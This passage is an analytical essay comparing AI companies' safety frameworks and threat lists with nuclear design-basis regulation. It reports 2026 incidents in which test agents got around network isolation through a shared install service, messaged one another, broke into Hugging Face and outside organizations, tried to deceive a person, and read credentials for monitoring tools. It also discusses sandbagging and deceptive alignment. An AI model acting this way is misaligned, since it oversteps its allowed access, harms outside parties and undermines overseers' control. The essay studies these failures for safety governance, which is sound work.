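Safeguards also need testing. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of matching the combined ability of all its bug-bounty participants to find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers from April to September. The result is limited because Anthropic judged it itself, and because the goal was meant to prepare for state-sponsored attackers, who are likely to be more capable than the bounty participants.

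### Entries added, dropped and moved

OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion, which it said it would handle through its usage rules and misuse investigations. Goldman and Kahn's Fortune article, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), described the change as OpenAI no longer seeing mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also moved nuclear and radiological weapons and long-range autonomy to a second tier, the Research Categories. That tier also includes sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests.

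OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring measurability is reasonable, because a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. But the requirement also puts the dangers that are hardest to test for in the tier without thresholds. Sandbagging is one of these, because a model that deliberately underperforms on tests makes their results unreliable.

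Google DeepMind, by contrast, added manipulation to its list in September 2025, two months after the EU's Code had included it. The company's 2024 list, as summarized in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. In February 2025 it added deceptive alignment, in which an AI hides its real goals. In April 2026 it introduced tracked capability levels, a new kind of threshold used in some areas alongside its critical capability levels, according to a later addition to its announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025).

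In its first policy, Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company reduced this to a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had chosen was dangerous enough to require those safeguards. At the same time it added a threshold for automated AI research, which it has had trouble defining ever since.

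The threshold is currently met if Anthropic's models could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI to advance twice as fast as it otherwise would, plausibly because of automation. For example, if developers use 3 times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become 3 times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. At twice that rate, one year would bring two normal years of progress, or a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much, because the overall trend might then continue.

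### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if it was far from every threshold or if the required safeguards were in place. If Anthropic could not put them in place immediately, it had to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another frontier developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's added risk would then be small.

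The rewrite of 24 February 2026 separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's goals for security and safeguards are now public targets that it grades itself on, "not hard commitments". It promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, but its own safeguards are weaker.

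Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's objection that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin's wider criticism by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including strict filtering of biology questions and a delay to its Mythos model.

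The argument is stronger for some of the listed dangers than for others. If a competitor already sells unfiltered help with weapons, a pause by Anthropic prevents less harm. But a competitor's carelessness does not reduce the danger that Anthropic's own systems will sabotage its research, and the rewrite loosened the commitment on that danger too. Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

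### OpenAI's revision after July 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would revise its safety framework, a month after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called the revision a rewrite. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would "evolve" the framework because of the incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level.

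Cyberattacks had been on OpenAI's list since 2023, but its monitoring did not cover every training run or evaluation in which a model could use tools. OpenAI had concentrated on models its employees were using and on its largest training runs. It now requires monitoring for all runs with tool use above a set level of capability. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert is of the most serious kind, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the runs it covers.

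In a separate post on 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behavior. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, though OpenAI doubted that such arguments could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. The company also believed that frontier training should have no live internet access.

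### Provisions for dangers that are not listed

For each model, signatories to the EU Code must list risks beyond the four it specifies that could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They must consider the model's characteristics and incidents involving similar models, decide which of the listed risks are systemic, and analyze those in the same way as the four. The *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a developer's document on the website of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, commits its developer to assessing the same four categories and identifying any others. But each developer runs this search itself, and has less work to do if it finds no additional risks.

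The American state laws have no equivalent, because their definitions of catastrophic risk cover only the dangers they list. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, but only to the definitions of which models and companies the law covers. Developers in both states must report serious incidents to the authorities, which could reveal an unlisted danger after something has gone wrong.

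OpenAI's 2023 framework included a workstream for "unknown unknowns", which was supposed to find new categories of risk as they emerged. Its Research Categories of 2025 instead cover dangers that the company has already identified. Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports how it chose its threat models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes a section to the claim that "threat modeling is sufficient" for misaligned AI, which at least gives outside reviewers an argument to dispute. Anthropic also plans to log all critical activity in its AI development and have AI systems search the logs for problems, which could reveal behavior that no threat model describes.

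### What outside assessments have found

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. All 12 include provisions on accountability and policy updates. Only eight set conditions for halting development, and seven address capability elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. If testers do too little of this, a model can appear to be below a threshold it has already crossed. The comparison does not establish whether the companies followed their policies.

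Anthropic reported in October 2024 that, during the policy's first year, one round of evaluations had finished three days late and some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk (Anthropic 2026, its running record of changes to the policy).

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside critique, welcomes the framework's tracked capability levels and stronger security standard. But it finds the new governance section thin and concludes that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited external accountability. Calvin made a related complaint about Anthropic's separate compliance framework, saying it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

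The most detailed check of a single threshold is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

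Five days later, Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research. Zinner (2026), in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that this rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers expected as well as observed progress. But Anthropic relied on a forecast, rather than a test result, to decide that it had met the threshold.

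Under the policy, this determination means that Anthropic must now obtain a full external review whenever a Risk Report covers such models and its public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The promises to delay development, which apply only to highly capable models, also become relevant, although they still depend on what competitors do.

OpenAI agreed in November to give four outside organizations access to its internal systems, partly to meet its commitments under a White House accord on AI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyze models during training. Transluce will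 look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

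## Whether AI threat lists share the weaknesses of the nuclear lists

The nuclear record supports a general argument against relying on a list of dangers:

1. Regulators and companies use a list to decide what to test and where to spend money.
2. Dangers that are missing from the list get little of either.
3. Serious failures often come from outside the list, or from a listed danger that people thought too small or too unlikely.
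4. An organization can therefore comply with every rule and still be unsafe, and people may mistake its compliance for safety.

The accident at Three Mile Island was not on the list of accidents that plants had to be designed to withstand. Fukushima Daiichi was designed for tsunamis, but the one that caused the accident was higher than its design assumed. AI developers have had threat lists only since 2023, so there is less evidence of whether their lists share these weaknesses. But in the summer of 2026, several organizations found that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had acted against outside systems during training or testing.

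### What companies test and pay for

Companies use their lists to direct effort. One developer, whose framework appears in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), wrote that starting from a few catastrophic outcomes let it concentrate on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological weapons "rather than spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks". This is a sensible use of limited staff, and the AEC reasoned in much the same way in 1966, when it focused on emergency cooling and postponed work on molten cores.

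It is less clear that dangers left off the AI lists get little testing. Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, yet the company began testing its models' hacking ability in February 2025. By July 2026 it had 141,006 test runs to review, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The policy did not tie required safeguards to the results, so the list affected what Anthropic had to do more than what it tested.

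The worst gap in 2026 had more to do with where a safeguard ran than with which dangers were listed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring software, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

### Agents that reached outside systems

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training research models that it did not intend to release. In many of the training runs it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they found ways around both restrictions. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, the agents broke into Hugging Face, mainly to look for solutions to the evaluation's tasks. They then got into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

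Staff had several chances to catch this. In late May, a team noticed that an agent was exchanging messages with others and that agents were reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert on 27 June led responders to the same activity, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, the security team repaired the affected service and the tests resumed. The people leading that response did not know about the message exchange or what it meant. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its summary that they "should have". Engineers' warnings after Davis-Besse stalled between departments in a similar way, but for 18 months rather than about six weeks.

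After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations in six runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. The models mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

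The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own case in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge. In ten of them, agents took 19 unauthorized actions directed at real people and organizations. The most serious attempts failed, one because the person an agent was trying to deceive refused to approve its submission. According to Axios, Meta has also said its models broke into real systems during testing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) mentions a second independent tester with further cases.

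| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the danger listed? | Yes, as cyberattacks | Tested for, but without a threshold | Staff had weighed the risk of internet access |
| Did people underestimate it? | Yes. Monitoring did not cover these tests | Yes. Tests with fictional targets looked low-risk | Yes. A judgment made for weaker models was out of date |
| Did one cause defeat several protections? | Yes. One shared service undid two kinds of isolation | Yes. One misunderstanding opened the network and made the instructions false | Not through a fault. Staff had switched protections off on purpose |

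OpenAI's case counts against the simplest version of the argument, because cyberattacks had been on its threat list since 2023. The EU Code covers both cyberattacks and loss of control. California's law covers a cyberattack that an AI carries out without meaningful human oversight, but only if it could do far more harm than these organizations reported. Anthropic's case fits the argument a little better, because its main policy set no threshold for the danger.

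The organizations misjudged where the danger would appear. Anthropic wrote that a test with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk" because nothing in it is real. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, titled her post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. These cases resemble the Fukushima tsunami more than the stuck valve at Three Mile Island, because people knew about the danger and underestimated it. TEPCO's first tsunami estimate stood for 36 years, whereas AISI's judgment went out of date within a few generations of models.

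The tests for a listed danger also caused the incidents, much as a device installed to protect against a hypothetical accident caused the 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor.

### How several protections failed together

OpenAI had given its agents access to one internal service so that they could install software, and the agents used it to get around the ban on internet access and the separation between agents. Both protections depended on the same equipment, much as the separate safety systems at Browns Ferry depended on cables that ran side by side. At Anthropic, the open network also made the models' instructions false, so an agent that trusted them had less reason to stop.

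All three organizations had also removed protections that customers would normally face, because they wanted to measure the most that a model can do. OpenAI ran its tests with reduced safeguards, Anthropic left out its usual classifiers and monitoring, and AISI disabled the developers' filters and allowed internet access. This made sense for the measurement, but it removed several layers at once and left containment as nearly the only protection. OpenAI had tested its isolated environments, and Anthropic thought its network was closed. AISI's containment protected its internal systems but was never meant to keep the agents off the internet.

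Two of the investigations also point to seemingly impossible tasks as a possible factor. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. At AISI, setup errors sometimes led agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules, although some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed.

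A company could apparently follow its framework and still run an unsafe test, as expected from the argument. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model at the High level before release, and in its summary of the incident the company names no provision of the framework that it broke. There is less evidence that anyone mistook compliance for safety. No regulator had licensed these tests, and outsiders were already criticizing the frameworks. OpenAI's staff seem to have trusted the isolated environments rather than compliance with the framework.

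### The nuclear comparison and its critics

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Much of this literature concerns weapons, including early attempts to control the bomb, deterrence between rival powers, and whether AI needs an agency like the IAEA. Newer works draw on the regulation of nuclear power and other hazardous industries. Wasil and colleagues, for example, want developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below limits set in advance.

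In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw on Fukushima. They cite Juraku and Sugawara's finding that Japan's nuclear governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while procedures remained formally correct. Kierans and colleagues fear that AI companies could do the same, so they want developers to document how they dealt with safety problems as well as whether they complied.

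Critics of the comparison object that AI is software and hard to monitor, that it changes quickly, and that private companies lead its development. They also say countries do not agree about its risks as they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Kapoor, another critic, notes that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, involve central control, physical limits and distinct catastrophic events. Kierans and colleagues answer that they are comparing AI with nuclear power plants, not weapons. More generally, Hatz thinks a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can teach us why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

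These objections weaken proposals for an AI version of the IAEA more than they weaken the argument about lists, which depends on how people behave once they have a list. The choice of cases is a bigger problem for that argument, because Three Mile Island and Fukushima are famous because the lists failed there, and nobody can count the accidents that plants avoided by meeting the rules.

### Where AI differs from reactors

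AI developers can revise their lists within months, which is the clearest advantage of these lists over the nuclear ones. OpenAI announced changes to its framework four weeks after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face attack, whereas the NRC took about 13 years to issue a rule on station blackout after the problem was recognized. But a company can drop a danger from its list just as quickly, as OpenAI did with persuasion, while a reactor's owner cannot do that on its own authority.

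The level of risk a threshold allows can also rise without anyone rewriting the threshold. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), most frameworks have companies assess whether a new model adds danger beyond what existing AI systems provide. If each new model raised a risk by 10 percent and a company accepted every increase as small, the risk would be 2.6 times as high after ten models.

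Reactor engineers can calculate decay heat and measure the largest pipe, so they know the worst case for at least some quantities. Nobody has a comparable theory of what an AI model might do. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) considers applying design-basis events to AI and suggests that it might be difficult to list enough of them. Without a known worst case, no single demanding test can stand in for the others, which makes AI lists weaker than nuclear ones.

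Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a partial solution. A simple, thoroughly checked guard can keep a system within safe limits without detailed knowledge of how the system works. Nuclear plants do this by monitoring a few pressures, temperatures and flows. A developer who cannot limit an agent's abilities may still be able to limit which machines it can reach.

Data on failures are scarce and hard to compare. About 8 percent of AISI's runs went wrong, roughly 1,900 times the rate of 1 in 23,500 among the runs that Anthropic reviewed. The two organizations counted different things under different conditions, so neither figure helps much in predicting the results of another test. Even within AISI's tests, 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 went wrong, compared with 1 of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

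Outside investigators have had little access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company had asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and June. The two official inquiries into Three Mile Island took about seven and ten months. METR has called for independent investigations of root causes and acknowledges that a full one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

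Scarce data are a bigger problem for frequency estimates than for lists, which do not need them. AI developers can also run the same situation thousands of times, which reactor engineers cannot do. After the attack, OpenAI built a test that measures how readily a model tries to compromise infrastructure. The results may be misleading if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, and AISI could not establish when its agents knew that their actions were real.

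Some AI threats adapt to defenses, unlike earthquakes. OpenAI rebuilt the service that its agents had misused, and by 8 July the agents had found another way to exchange messages through it. This counts against threat lists, and also against any calculation that multiplies the failure rates of separate safeguards, because an attacker will search for the combination that fails. Security engineers have a counterpart to the design-basis accident, called a design-basis threat, which describes the attackers a system must withstand. Because attackers improve, someone has to keep that description up to date.

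Unlike pipes, adaptable systems can also learn to behave better. Some of OpenAI's agents recognized the attack as wrong and refused to join in. Anthropic's newest model stopped when it realized that its target was real, while an older one carried on. However, Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three separate incidents.

Many AI safeguards are voluntary. Before the blackout rule, most American reactor owners had no formal program to keep their emergency generators reliable. Voluntary AI threat lists probably have the same weakness, which is a reason to make them binding rather than abandon them.

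### What lists are good for

A company can test for a named danger, and outsiders can check whether it did. OpenAI could judge whether its Astra model had reached the Critical level only because it had defined that level in writing. A regulator can enforce a specific requirement more easily than a general duty to be careful. According to Kierans and colleagues, even voluntary standards may have some legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by what is reasonable and can find a common practice inadequate.

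Protection against a listed danger can also work against an unlisted one. OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the test when run with the controls and instructions of ordinary ChatGPT. It also calculated that its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behavior it found.

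Companies had built many of these protections for customer products, but the protections would apparently also have worked against agents acting on their own during tests. Similarly, the containment at Three Mile Island was designed for a pipe break but also withstood a hydrogen burn. However, the companies themselves estimated how well the AI protections would have worked, with hindsight, and OpenAI's calculation used the monitoring system it had after the attack. The protections were also missing from the tests where they would have helped.

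### Searching for hazards systematically

Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check that the software met its specification. The accidents have come from errors in the safety requirements, which engineers derive from a list of hazards. In the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. These accidents support the claim that serious failures often come from hazards that people left out or underestimated, even in an industry with far more experience than AI.

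Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such hazards. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, points out that AI developers mention workshops, internal discussions and forecasts by experts, but no structured method. STPA has four steps:

- Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them.
- They draw a diagram of the people, teams and software that control each part of the system.
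- They ask how each control action could be unsafe. Someone might fail to take it, take it when it does harm, take it at the wrong time, or keep it up for too long or too short a time.
- They work out what could cause each of these unsafe actions.

At Three Mile Island, one control action was running the emergency pumps. An analyst who asked what would happen if someone stopped the pumps too soon would have had to consider why an operator might do that, and could have found the misleading pressurizer gauge. For OpenAI, one control action was stopping an evaluation after an alert, and the corresponding question was why staff might let the evaluation continue.

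Mylius's worked example, an AI agent doing research inside a company, covers only the period after deployment, but it includes a delayed shutdown among the unsafe actions. The 2026 incidents happened during testing, so the analysis would have covered them only if analysts had included tests in the system they were studying. STPA also starts from hazards that someone has already named. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose correction "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That study concerned the reliability of Google's services, and the estimate is a judgment made afterwards. The study suggests that the method takes little labor, but it is weak evidence of how many AI hazards the method would miss.

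### Estimating probabilities for AI

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes using Bayesian networks to set limits on cyber risk. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each event depends on its causes. Analysts can use new evidence, such as a test result, to update every estimate connected to it. The paper also criticizes companies for leaving unclear whether a threshold assumes a novice or an expert attacker, an assumption that a network would have to make explicit.

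*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative safety target in which the chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people must stay below one in 10 million a year. The numbers needed to apply such a target are hard to find, because nobody can check them by experience. The AEC had the same problem with a similar goal it set itself for single types of reactor accident.

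Even large numbers of tests give limited assurance. Suppose that Anthropic had found no failures at all in its 141,006 runs. With 95 percent confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as

3 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 1 in 47,000

and a company making a million such runs a year could expect up to about 21 failures. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. At OpenAI, agents in separate runs shared discoveries, and at Anthropic, one misunderstanding affected several runs. A risk estimate may still help a company compare two safeguards, but it would be a poor basis for leaving a danger off the list, as the NRC's 2026 proposal would allow for rare reactor events.

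### Safety cases

In September OpenAI proposed that developers should ideally write a safety case, a full argument from evidence that a system is safe, before continuing frontier training. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British regulators formally introduced the idea for nuclear power in 1965. The developer must assume that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, just as Japan's regulator put it on the plant's operator at Tsuruga.

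Buhl and colleagues say that an AI developer must show that it followed its framework and explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable, including why a model below the thresholds is safe. This addresses the mistake of treating compliance as safety. For example, a reviewer might ask OpenAI why safeguards that begin at release are sufficient for a model that can attack other systems during testing.

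Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Critics say they can create false assurance because a good case is very hard to write and review. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm what a developer already believes. They also find that most AI safety cases argue only that a finished model is safe to release, whereas engineers in other industries start the case at the beginning of development and update it until the system is retired. A case written only for release would have come too late for the 2026 incidents. OpenAI's proposal, which applies during training, is closer to what Feakins and colleagues want.

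Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had earlier suggested that AI companies were unlikely to produce safety cases strong enough to give high assurance and should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that complacency and confirmation bias are the main hazards. Their version of the safety case requires authors to write down specific doubts, called defeaters, and either refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. One such doubt might be that a supposedly isolated test computer is connected to the internet. Somebody still has to think of each doubt, but a reviewer can add a missing one without new rules.

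### Stopping before the cause is clear

After Three Mile Island, symptom-based procedures let reactor crews act before they had diagnosed the problem, and FLEX equipment works no matter what cut the power. An AI company can similarly decide in advance to stop an agent that behaves strangely and to investigate afterwards.

Two alerts in 2026 show the difference a prompt response can make. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff looked at suspicious activity and let the evaluation continue. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour of the alert it had ended every run of the evaluation and isolated the machines. AISI could do this without a threat model that covered the behavior. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. It eventually wants severe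 problems to trigger an automatic shutdown.

Agents can do harm before they are stopped. AISI's agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July, three days before the alert, and AISI admits that in several cases only a person's vigilance prevented worse harm. Frequent false alarms could also teach staff to ignore the alerts. Bloomfield and Rushby add that preparing for unforeseen events can conflict with preparing for known ones. Spare capacity and more varied equipment help with surprises, but they cost more and may make the system less efficient at handling expected dangers.

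Agents may also be able to attack the response system. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on the company's systems during the July break-in, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Agents that can reach a monitoring system may be able to disable it, just as a flood can disable an emergency pump stored below the water level.
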